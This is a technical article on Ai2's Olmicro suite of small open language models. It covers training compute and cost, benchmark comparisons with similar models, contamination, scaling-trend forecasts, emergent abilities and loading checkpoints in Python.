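Restarting has some drawbacks. A fresh optimizer starts with too few past steps to average over, so developers usually raise the learning rate gradually from zero. This phase is short, because the averages in common optimizers cover at most about a thousand steps, while Olmicro's mid-training lasts about 16,000. More seriously, raising the rate again moves the model away from the solution it had settled into, and the model may lose some of what it learned.

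*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a model for agentic tasks. Its developers also reset the optimizer at the start of each mid-training stage and raised the learning rate gradually so the optimizer's averages could adapt to the new data. They tried several peak learning rates and found that 5% of the pretraining maximum gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

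Most sizes of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, instead ended pretraining at the peak learning rate and left the decay to mid-training (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Mid-training started from an average of the last few pretraining checkpoints, and averaging has an effect like a decay. This approach avoids lowering the rate only to raise it again. But the model at the end of pretraining has not been through a decay, which would be a disadvantage in a suite for studying the stages separately. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, is closer to Olmicro because its learning rate decays at the end of pretraining and again in each of its two main mid-training stages.

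Because Ai2 released Olmicro's training states, researchers can directly measure the effect of starting mid-training with a fresh optimizer. They could run mid-training twice from the end of pretraining, once with the optimizer's old averages and once without, keeping the data and learning rates the same.

### Computation, time and money

The factor of 6 in $6ND$ comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. For all three stages of Olmicro 2.7B, this gives

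$$6 \times 2.535\times10^{9} \times 5.27\times10^{12} \approx 8.0\times10^{22}$$

Park's figure of 103 days on one eight-B300 machine assumes 50% utilization, meaning that the processors do useful work at half their maximum speed. Eight processors run for about $7.1\times10^7$ processor-seconds in 103 days, so each has to perform about $1.13\times10^{15}$ operations per second. At 50% utilization, each processor's maximum speed would be about $2.25\times10^{15}$ operations per second. The same maximum reproduces the estimates for the other four sizes, so Ai2 evidently used this calculation or one very like it.

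According to Ai2's announcement, training the 2.7B model takes about a week on 16 such machines. The estimate of 103 machine-days works out to 6.4 days on 16 machines, which is also about a week.

Half the maximum speed is realistic for a well-tuned run. Amirkhanyan and colleagues reached up to 57.4% in their reproduction of Olmo 3 7B, though on Google's processors and with a different architecture. At 40%, Olmicro 2.7B would take 129 machine-days. The formula also omits some computation, including the attention scores, which take more work for longer inputs, and possibly the final layer, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If that layer is as large as the embedding table, it adds about 30% to the computation for the smallest model and 6% for the largest.

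This can be converted into money using the Olmo 3 report's rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, an older Nvidia processor. The report also gives enough detail to calculate the actual speed of Ai2's H100s. The first 5.5 trillion tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 9.5 days on 512 processors plus 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. That works out at $3.0\times10^{14}$ operations per second for each processor. The last two columns of the table apply this speed and price to Olmicro.

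| Model | Operations | Days on one eight-B300 machine | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | $7.9\times10^{20}$ | 1.0 | 730 | $1,500 |
| 450M | $2.2\times10^{21}$ | 2.8 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| 810M | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 8.8 | 6,400 | $13,000 |
| 1.4B | $2.2\times10^{22}$ | 28 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| 2.7B | $8.0\times10^{22}$ | 103 | 74,000 | $150,000 |

The five runs come to just over $200,000 in total, and the largest accounts for more than 70% of that. A B300 is likely to cost more per hour than an H100, but it also does more computation in that hour. If it reaches 50% utilization, it is cheaper for Olmicro at any price below about $7.50 an hour.

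These amounts cover only the final runs. Ai2 also paid for staff, storage, evaluation and the experiments behind the recipe. Someone who reuses the recipe avoids much of that expense. They could train the 275M model twice, with one change between the runs, for about $3,000.

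## Comparing the models with others of their size

Ai2's 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro model, which took roughly $150,000 worth of computing to produce, averages close to 57 out of 100 on OlmoBaseEval, Ai2's collection of benchmarks for base models. SmolLM3 3B, a slightly larger open model that Hugging Face released in July 2025, scores about the same but trained on more than twice as much text. But two other models of about this size beat Olmicro in mathematics and code, and one of them trained on only half as much text as Olmicro.

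### Testing a model that only continues text

To get a base model to answer a question rather than write more questions, testers put worked examples in the prompt, usually a handful of questions each followed by an answer in the same layout. The most likely continuation after the last question is then an answer in that layout. The test program cuts off the output when the model starts writing a new question.

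Multiple-choice questions can be scored in two ways without having the model generate text. One lists the options as A to D in the prompt and checks which letter the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Small models often stay at chance level in this format, even on facts they picked up in training, because they haven't learned to connect each letter with its option. The other leaves out the list and computes the probability of each option's full text as a continuation of the question.

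With that second method, the same model can be marked right or wrong depending on whether the test software is set to adjust for answer length. Suppose a model gives the single token "oxygen" a probability of 0.3, and each of the two tokens in "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the token probabilities gives "carbon dioxide" 0.25, so "oxygen" wins. If the software instead averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, "oxygen" gets $-1.20$ and "carbon dioxide" gets $-0.69$, so the longer answer wins.

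In other tests the model writes out its answer. For mathematics, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. For code, it runs the model's program on test inputs. Short answers in words often get partial credit through the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer and $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. If the reference is "carbon dioxide" and the model writes "carbon dioxide gas", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.8.

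Scores on written answers depend partly on formatting. A model can work out the right number but be marked wrong because it adds a remark containing another number. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, natolambert, who worked on that model, points to such problems in a comparison of small models, for Qwen on the reading test DROP and for Gemma 3 on GSM8K. Developers also test their own models with different numbers of worked examples, which makes their published scores hard to compare. Ai2 avoided this by testing Olmicro and its competitors again with a single program, olmo-eval, which it has released.

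### What OlmoBaseEval measures

Ai2 assembled OlmoBaseEval while developing Olmo 3. It has five groups of benchmarks, each illustrated here with an invented task in its style.

| Group | Some of its benchmarks | A task in this style |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | ARC, SciQ, science subjects in MMLU | Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Helium |
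| Multiple choice, other subjects | Humanities and social sciences in MMLU, PIQA | How do you stop a door from squeaking? A. Oil the hinges B. Paint the handle |
| Generative question answering | DROP, SQuAD, CoQA | After a passage about a football game with field goals of 23, 35 and 41 yards: how much longer was the longest than the shortest? |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | A baker sells 12 loaves at $4 and 5 at $3. How much money does she take in? |
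| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | Write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. |

The overall score is the plain average of the five group scores, so a benchmark in a small group counts for more. In the version Ai2 used for Olmo 3, the mathematics group had three benchmarks and the group for other subjects had eleven. With those groups, a ten-point change on one mathematics benchmark would move the overall score by 0.67 points, compared with 0.18 for a benchmark in the larger group.

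Some reading tests also count twice. Ai2 turned DROP, SQuAD, CoQA and two others into multiple-choice questions, put these versions in the group for other subjects, and kept the originals in the generative question answering group. A model that is good at finding answers in a passage therefore scores higher in two of the five groups.

Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right but almost no mathematics or code problems, so a model that only guessed would average around 10. Ai2 reports an average of 27.4 for the smallest Olmicro, well above that level and a little less than half the score of the largest.

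### A tie with SmolLM3

Ai2 compared Olmicro with 37 other open base models, ranging from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, according to Park. The announcement lists averages of 56.5 for Olmicro 2.7B and 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, while Park cites 56.6 and 56.9 from the technical report.

Neither document explains the difference. Rounding could explain Olmicro's extra 0.1, since averaging five rounded scores can give a slightly different result from averaging the exact ones. But it can't explain the change from 56.7 to 56.9, so Ai2 probably reran some tests or changed a scoring detail between the two documents.

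Such differences are too small to matter. On a test with $n$ questions, a model that gets a share $p$ of them right has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

HumanEval has 164 problems, so at 30% correct the standard error is 3.6 points. GSM8K has 1,319, so its standard error at 60% correct is 1.3 points. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error further. But even if each group score had a standard error of only one point, the standard error of the gap between two models' overall averages would be about 0.6 points (a little less in practice, because both models answer the same questions), so a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 is too small to tell the models apart.

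The tie covers a small difference in strengths. Local Model Watch gives the scores for generative question answering, and the average of the other four groups follows from the announcement's totals:

| | Olmicro 2.7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Generative question answering | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Average of the other four groups | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Average of all five groups | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Olmicro's lead over Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B is larger in generative question answering, at 68.6 to 64.5. Park reports that Olmicro is behind both Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and code. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is also a hybrid, with attention and Mamba2 running in parallel in each layer.

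An overall average is a poor guide for anyone who needs one particular ability. Someone building a tool to extract facts from documents has a reason to try Olmicro, while someone who wants a small model to complete code should probably start with Qwen or Falcon. Olmicro's lower mathematics score matters less to a researcher, as long as it is far enough above zero for changes to be measurable.

Ai2's larger model, Olmo 3 7B, averages 61.7 across its five group scores after mid-training, about five points above Olmicro 2.7B. The gap is approximate because Ai2 tested the larger model with an earlier version of its software.

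### Scores for the computation spent

Ai2 supports its claim of efficiency with token counts, but computation is a better measure because it also depends on model size. The figures below are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token and the developers' published token counts.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Training tokens | Operations | Relative to Olmicro 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
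| Falcon-H1 3B | about 2.9 billion | 2.5 trillion | $4.4\times10^{22}$ | 0.5 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.5 billion | 5.27 trillion | $8.0\times10^{22}$ | 1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.8 billion | 11.2 trillion | $1.9\times10^{23}$ | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.8 billion | 18 trillion | $3.0\times10^{23}$ | 3.7 |

By this estimate, Olmicro matches SmolLM3 with a little over 40% of the computation. Dividing each model's score by its operations would be misleading because scores rise much more slowly than computation. Olmicro 275M scores almost half as much as the 2.7B model with a hundredth of the computation, so this ratio would make it look about fifty times as efficient. It is fairer to compare the scores of models that used similar amounts of computation.

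From the smallest Olmicro model to the largest, computation rises about a hundredfold and the average score rises by 29 points, or about 4.4 points for each doubling. At that rate, SmolLM3's additional computation should have added about five points. That estimate is probably too high, because Olmicro's larger models have more parameters as well as more training text. Nearly all of SmolLM3's additional computation went into training on more text, which helps less than increasing both.

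Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on several languages, while OlmoBaseEval is in English, so some of SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion training tokens went into abilities that this comparison doesn't measure. The efficiency claim holds for English benchmarks, but that doesn't show that Ai2's recipe could produce an equally good multilingual model from half as much text.

According to Ai2's announcement, Falcon-H1 was the only model it could compare that scored higher than Olmicro at a similar compute budget. By the estimate above, the 3B version needed about half as much computation as Olmicro, so it is more efficient on these benchmarks. Its architecture is unlikely to be the main reason, since hybrids with Gated DeltaNet did better than hybrids with Mamba2 in Merrill and colleagues' matched runs. Those runs, though, put the two kinds of layer one after the other, not side by side as in Falcon-H1. The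 training data is a more likely explanation. The Technology Innovation Institute has not released that data, so outsiders can't test this by training an Olmicro-style model on it.

### The models left out of the compute comparison

Ai2 estimated computation only for models that were not distilled and whose developers have published a token count, which the formula requires. The formula would underestimate the computation for distilled models because it covers only the student. If a teacher with 27 billion parameters processes every token that a 1-billion-parameter student trains on, the student takes 6 billion operations per token. The teacher only makes predictions, which takes two operations per parameter, or 54 billion per token. The formula would therefore miss nine tenths of the computation, not counting what it took to train the teacher.

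The exclusions are reasonable, but they limit what Ai2's statement about Falcon-H1 covers, because they remove the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, among others. A comparison for someone who wants to run a model and doesn't care how it got its abilities should include them.

The distinction between distilled and ordinary training is also blurry. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the last part of the model's main pretraining used a mixture with 13% mathematics, including instruction and reasoning data sets such as OpenMathReasoning. Larger reasoning models wrote the solutions in OpenMathReasoning. SmolLM3 therefore learned from text that other models had produced, though not from a teacher's probabilities, and the estimate excludes the computation used to produce that text. The same is true of Ai2's Olmo 3, whose mid-training mix contains reasoning written by larger models, and probably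 of Olmicro.

### The smaller models and their peers

Other developers often train their small models on nearly as much text as their large ones, but Ai2 did not, so the smaller Olmicro models are at a greater disadvantage in comparisons with models of their size.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Training tokens | Operations | Relative to Olmicro 450M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 450M | 0.38 billion | 0.95 trillion | $2.2\times10^{21}$ | 1 |
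| SmolLM2 360M | 0.31 billion | 4 trillion | $7.5\times10^{21}$ | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.36 billion | 18 trillion | $3.9\times10^{22}$ | 18 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B took more computation to train than Olmicro 1.4B, so it would be surprising if Olmicro 450M matched it on every benchmark. A lower score would be little evidence about the quality of Ai2's recipe. Olmicro 1.4B is closer to Qwen2.5 0.5B in training computation, but it takes more than three times as much computation to run. The right comparison depends on whether the reader cares more about computation in training or in use.

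### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when benchmark questions end up in the training text. If a share $c$ of the questions has leaked and the model has memorized all of those, a model with a true accuracy of $a$ will score

$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

If 10% of the questions leaked, a model that would otherwise score 50% would score 55%. That 5-point gain is larger than most of the gaps between the models here.

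Outsiders can search Olmicro's training data directly for leaked test questions, for instance with Ai2's program decon. They can then drop those questions and recompute the score, which takes much less computation than retraining the model. The same is possible for SmolLM3, because the European Open Source AI Index's *SmolLM* links to the pretraining sources. Hugging Face also published the exact weight of each data set in its training configurations, which researchers can use to estimate how often a leaked question appeared during training.

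Alibaba and the Technology Innovation Institute have not published the training data for Qwen2.5 and Falcon-H1, the two models that beat Olmicro in mathematics and code, so outsiders cannot run this check on them. In one indirect test in 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of the text of problems from MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer than 5%. The Qwen model could not do this with problems published after Qwen2.5's release.

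That is strong evidence that the Qwen model had trained on the problems. But that model is larger than Qwen2.5 3B and specialized in mathematics, so the result doesn't show how much of the 3B model's score on OlmoBaseEval comes from memorized problems. It would take little time to repeat the test on the 3B model, or to test all four models on mathematics problems written after the newest of them finished training. Until someone runs such tests, Olmicro's deficit in mathematics is less certain than its published scores suggest.

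### A benchmark from the same institute

Ai2 designed OlmoBaseEval to help it choose data and settings for Olmo 3, and Olmicro inherits much from that work. This can raise Olmicro's scores on OlmoBaseEval even if no test questions leaked into its training data. If Ai2 tries many data mixes and keeps the ones with the best scores, it will also keep choices that help with these particular tasks and little else. Developers of other models had different benchmarks in mind.

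This effect is easiest to imagine in generative question answering, Olmicro's best group relative to its rivals. Ai2's mid-training mix for Olmo 3 included questions and answers generated from Wikipedia articles, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. If Olmicro used the same mix, it trained on a task very similar to SQuAD's. The data was meant to improve reading in general, and it may well have done so. Researchers could test this by comparing Olmicro with SmolLM3 on passages from another source, such as court decisions, with questions in an unfamiliar layout.

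Some of Olmicro's 4.1-point lead over Qwen2.5 3B in this group may also come from formatting rather than better reading, if Qwen2.5 3B has the same trouble with the layout of DROP that natolambert noticed in a Qwen model. Anyone with a single graphics processor can check this by rerunning Qwen2.5 3B in olmo-eval and reading the answers marked wrong.

The four benchmarks that Ai2 held out while developing Olmo 3 would be a useful second test of Olmicro against its peers. Benchmarks not used in any Olmo project would be better still, because Ai2 has since seen how its models do on those four.

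Base scores also don't reliably predict how a model will do after post-training. According to natolambert, the OLMo 2 1B team had its model "sitting around" for some time and discovered that it was among the best of its size only when they compared post-trained versions. He says the biggest problem is that they don't know which base scores indicate a strong model.

### Independent tests

The scores published in the first days after the release are Ai2's own, and the Korean and Japanese accounts repeat them. An outside test could follow the example of Universal Computing Research's *Small language model evaluation*, an index of compact models that uses six benchmarks. It corrects for guessing by computing

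$$\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $g$ the score expected from guessing. On four-option questions, 62.5% correct becomes 50%, and chance level becomes zero.

The index also gives 95% intervals, and models share a rank when the evidence doesn't show which is better. In July 2026, before Olmicro came out, Liquid AI's LFM2 350M (43.2, interval 42.0 to 44.2) shared first place with Qwen2.5 0.5B (43.0, interval 41.9 to 44.0), although LFM2 was more than ten points ahead on one benchmark and four points behind on another. LFM2 was instruction-tuned and Qwen was a base model, so the fairest comparison for Olmicro in such an index would be with the base models. Gemma 3 270M, in third place, is the closest in size to the smallest Olmicro.

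## Predicting the largest model from the smaller ones

Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the OlmoBaseEval scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and extended it to 2.7 billion parameters to predict the largest model's score. According to Ai2, the prediction was within 0.3 points of the 2.7B model's actual average, 56.5.

Developers want such forecasts because they can't afford to try many recipes on a large model. Training one takes months and a lot of money, according to WATTBA's Dutch news item on the release, *Ai2 opent de training van vijf kleine taalmodellen voor onderzoek* (2026). Developers therefore test their ideas on small models and need to know how far to trust the results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, according to its 2023 technical report.

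### A straight line and where it must bend

A log-linear fit assumes that the score $s$ rises by the same amount every time the number of parameters $N$ doubles:

$$s=a+b\log_2 N$$

Here $b$ is the gain per doubling. The usual method, least squares, chooses the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores.

The smallest model scores 27.4 and the largest 56.5. A line through these two points is not Ai2's own fit, which left out the largest model, but it is useful as an illustration:

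$$b=\frac{56.5-27.4}{\log_2(2{,}700/275)}=\frac{29.1}{3.30}\approx 8.8$$

This line rises by 8.4 points between 1.4B and 2.7B, so an error of 0.3 is small compared with the change Ai2 was trying to predict.

The line would pass 100, the highest possible score, after about five more doublings, at a little over 80 billion parameters. It would fall to 10, roughly the score for pure guessing, at about 70 million. The real scores must therefore level off at both ends, and Olmicro's five models happen to lie in between, where a straight line can work well.

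Ai2's test could still have failed. If the average had followed a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve that starts at 10, levels off at 100 and passes through the same two end scores, a straight line fitted to the four smaller models would have predicted a score about two points too low at 2.7B. The result is therefore some evidence that the average rises almost in a straight line over this range.

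### How much one good forecast shows

The forecast is based on only four models, so it depends heavily on the largest of them. If the 1.4B model had scored one point higher, the prediction for the 2.7B model would be 1.07 points higher. If the 275M model had scored one point higher, the line would be flatter and the prediction would be 0.54 points lower.

If each group score had a random error of one point, each model's average would have an error of about 0.45 points, and the prediction would typically differ from the real score by about 0.7 points even if the true trend were perfectly straight. The two would be within 0.3 points of each other only about a third of the time. Either the scores are less noisy than that or Ai2 was a little lucky, and a second forecast could easily be further off.

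The forecast also took substantial compute. By Park's figures, the four smaller models took about 41 machine-days to train, 39% of the time for the 2.7B model. The three smallest took only 12.6 machine-days. Readers can use the released evaluation results to check whether those three alone would have predicted the results of the two largest models, which would take less compute and be a harder test.

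A good forecast of an average can also hide bad forecasts of its parts. If mathematics came out six points higher than expected and code six points lower, the average would still be exactly right. The benchmark's design also makes its average easier to predict than the score on a new task would be. When Ai2's researchers assembled OlmoBaseEval for Olmo 3, they grouped similar tasks, studied how scores change with scale, and enlarged or dropped the noisiest tests. These choices make sense for a benchmark that guides development.

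The most important limit is that the larger models also trained on more text. A formula that allows for both effects is

$$s=c+p\log_2 N+q\log_2 D$$

where $D$ is the number of pretraining tokens. Because Ai2 kept $D$ proportional to $N$, the five finished models reveal only the sum $p+q$, about 8.8 points per doubling. All of this could come from size, or half from size and half from text, and the line would look the same. But the two cases give different predictions for a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text as Olmicro 2.7B. The first gives 65.3 and the second 60.9.

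Olmo 3 7B offers a rough check. The illustrative line gives about 69 at 7 billion parameters, but Olmo 3 scored 61.7. It was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, while Olmicro's rule would have required 14 trillion. Drawing the line against computation instead of size gives a much closer 63 or 64. Olmo 3 also has a different architecture, and Ai2 tested it with earlier software, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes to the gap. Still, it suggests treating Ai2's trend as a forecast of the effect of more training computation, not of more parameters alone.

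### Forecasting single tasks

Ai2 had attempted a harder forecast in 2024. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. They used these models to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on individual benchmarks. Training the ladder took about 1% of the computation needed for the two large models.

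Each prediction took two steps. The first predicted the task loss, the penalty for giving the correct answers a low probability, from model size and token count. The second converted this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. This method treats model size and token count separately, which Olmicro's line cannot do, and the curve allows for the floor and ceiling on accuracy.

On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions for both large models were within two points. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on these tests tended to be noisier. Their errors are much larger than Ai2's 0.3 points, but their predictions were for single tasks and for models at least five times the size of any in the ladder. Olmicro 2.7B is only about twice the size of the next model down.

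Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalyzed earlier results and found that benchmark performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

More sizes would make it easier to check a fit and notice a bend in the trend before extrapolating. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures, uses six sizes for each of its two baseline designs, plus a larger model for extrapolation. The larger model has 2.64 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 design and 3.36 billion in the Olmo 3 design.

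### Choosing between recipes

Often a developer only needs to know which of two recipes will produce the better large model, not what that model will score. A forecast that is five points too low for both recipes still leads to the right choice. But a forecast with a two-point error may not help at all if the recipes differ by one point.

*DataDecide* (2025), by Ian Magnusson and colleagues at Ai2, tested such choices directly. They trained models on 25 data sets, at sizes up to 1 billion parameters and on up to 100 billion tokens, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. For each pair of data sets, they then checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

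They also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several sizes, but none led to better decisions for the same amount of computation. Someone choosing between data sets may therefore do better by comparing them at one small size than by fitting a trend for each.

How the small models are scored matters a lot. A small model may get nearly every coding problem wrong whichever data set it is trained on, so its accuracy doesn't show which data set is better. But it may still give correct programs a higher probability after training on one of them. Using measures based on such probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues could choose the right data set more than 80% of the time on benchmarks including MMLU and HumanEval, with only 0.01% of the large model's computation.

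David Heineman and colleagues explained why some benchmarks are better guides than others in *Signal and Noise* (2025). They compared how widely a benchmark separates better models from worse ones with how much one model's score fluctuates between nearby training steps. If scores range over ten points between models, small experiments can be informative when the fluctuation is half a point, but when it is five points, the best recipe may only have scored highest because its final checkpoint happened to land on a high score. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduced this problem.

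Even a clear ranking of data sets can be misleading. Jiachen Wang and colleagues showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that slightly changing the training settings could change which data set looked better. Researchers usually use the same settings for every data set to keep the comparison fair, but the best settings differ between data sets, and a developer would tune them for the full-size model. Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a lower learning rate than usual, which brought the small models' rankings much closer to those of large, well-tuned models.

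The ranking of designs can also change with size. In Merrill and colleagues' small runs, the Mamba2 hybrid and the hybrid with seven recurrent layers per attention layer fell behind other designs only at the larger sizes, so a developer who trained only the smallest models might have chosen either for a large one. Gated DeltaNet hybrids kept their advantage over transformers at larger sizes, and according to the paper's abstract, quoted by Interconnects, the results of the small runs agreed with those of Olmo Hybrid's full pretraining run.

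Olmicro has only one recipe, so its smooth trend doesn't show that a recipe that does better at 275M would also do better at 2.7B. To test that, researchers would have to train models of at least two sizes with the same change to the recipe. Adding a modified 275M and a modified 810M model to the suite would take about ten machine-days.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Ai2 also examined the model sizes and training budgets at which different abilities appear. Many are present even in the smallest model, which can answer multiple-choice questions and solve some mathematics and coding problems. Competition mathematics is much harder for these models. Local Model Watch reports that the 2.7B base model scores 37.4% on MATH-500 but only 1.5% on AIME 2026, which uses problems from a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad. An ability that first appears at 1.4B, for example,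 may depend on the extra training text rather than the model's size.

Since Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022, researchers have disputed whether abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example was a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

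Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose a problem has ten steps and any mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, solves the problem with probability $p^{10}$. The table gives the results for five imaginary models whose accuracy per step rises evenly.

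| Accuracy per step | Whole problem correct | Negative logarithm of the previous column |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.1 |

On a test with 100 such problems, the first two models would probably solve none. The fourth would solve about 11 and the fifth about 35, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly, although each model's accuracy per step was ten percentage points higher than the last one's. The last column falls fairly evenly, so it is much easier to extend to a larger model. OpenAI used a logarithm of this kind to forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval.

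The same reasoning may explain some of the gap between Olmicro's two mathematics scores. If a model solves 37.4% of one set of problems, it should solve only about $0.374^4$, or 2%, of problems that take four times as many steps of equal difficulty. AIME problems also require harder steps, so their length can't explain the whole gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues supported their argument with GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit according to how many digits would need to be changed, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, the smaller models were right more often than chance. They also found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, occurred with just two kinds of score, neither of which gives partial credit.

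Defenders of emergence can reply that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people need. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a model's usefulness can jump even if the model improves gradually. This is a good reason to keep reporting such scores, but it doesn't justify forecasting from them alone.

A stronger objection is that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On some tests, including MMLU, accuracy stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, which was about the same for models of different sizes, and then began to rise. On MMLU, the threshold remained under measures that give partial credit. Multiple-choice tests may be a special case, though, because small models have trouble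 with the lettered format.

All-or-nothing scoring clearly creates some apparent jumps, but Du and colleagues' results suggest it probably doesn't create all of them. Developers can sometimes use small models to predict whether a larger one will have an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training small models further on a task made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. They used the way this size shifted to predict, in some cases, whether a model with up to four times the computation would have the ability without the extra training. Adjacent Olmicro sizes differ by about that much computation.

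Chance can also make an ability seem to emerge at a particular size. For *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks, using different random seeds. At some sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but a series with one model per size could show either a sudden jump or a steady rise. Olmicro has one model per size, so a jump between two of its models could also be due to chance. Retraining the smaller model with other seeds would help test whether the ability needs the larger size.

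## Running experiments from the checkpoints

Training even the smallest Olmicro model from scratch takes about a day on an eight-processor machine. Researchers can answer many questions with less computing by testing the saved checkpoints or starting a new run from one of them. Ai2 suggests using the suite to trace how abilities emerge, branch from a checkpoint to try a different training recipe, and compare designs under matched conditions.

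### Loading a model and a checkpoint

The easiest way to load Olmicro is with Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to Local Model Watch, this requires PyTorch 2.11.0, a Transformers release of at least 5.12 but below 5.16, and flash-linear-attention 0.5.2, a library of fast code for the recurrent layers. Pip, Python's package installer, can install all three.

A Hugging Face repository can hold many versions of a model, called revisions, and Ai2 usually stores each checkpoint as one. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* gives the naming pattern for Olmicro's predecessor, in which `stage1-step10000` is the pretraining checkpoint at step 10,000. The prefixes `stage2` and `stage3` mark checkpoints from mid-training and long-context extension. Olmicro's names may follow another pattern, so the program below first lists them, then loads one checkpoint and runs the "keys on the cabinet"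 test on it.

```python
import torch
from huggingface_hub import list_repo_refs
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "allenai/olmicro-1.4b-base"
print([b.name for b in list_repo_refs(name).branches])

revision = "stage1-step10000"   # replace with a name from the list
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name, revision=revision)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, revision=revision).to("cuda")

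def token(word):
    return tokenizer(word, add_special_tokens=False).input_ids[0]

text = tokenizer("The keys on the cabinet", return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
with torch.no_grad():
    logp = model(input_ids=text.input_ids).logits[0, -1].log_softmax(-1)
print((logp[token(" are")] - logp[token(" is")]).item())
```

The last line prints the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A positive number means the model gives "are" the higher probability, and 0.69 means it gives "are" twice the probability of "is". Without the `revision` argument, the library loads the finished model and gives no warning, so an experiment that produces identical scores at every checkpoint probably omits it.

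Less software supports hybrid layers than ordinary transformers. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Olmo Hybrid can run without flash-linear-attention, using slower PyTorch code. The same may be true of Olmicro, but it needs a plugin for fast generation with vLLM, a popular program for running models.

A model in the Transformers format has only its weights, so to continue a run exactly, a researcher has to load the training state in Ai2's training software. If that state stores each parameter and its two optimizer values at 32 bits, it takes about 3.3 GB for the 275M model and 32 GB for the 2.7B model. Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers*, a tutorial for the OLMo-core training library, explains how to replace the model, the data loader or the optimizer. It recommends starting from its example even for reproducing an official run. Small changes don't require editing the script. For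 Olmo Hybrid, adding `--train_module.optim.lr=3e-4` to the launch command changes only the learning rate.

### Measuring one ability across checkpoints

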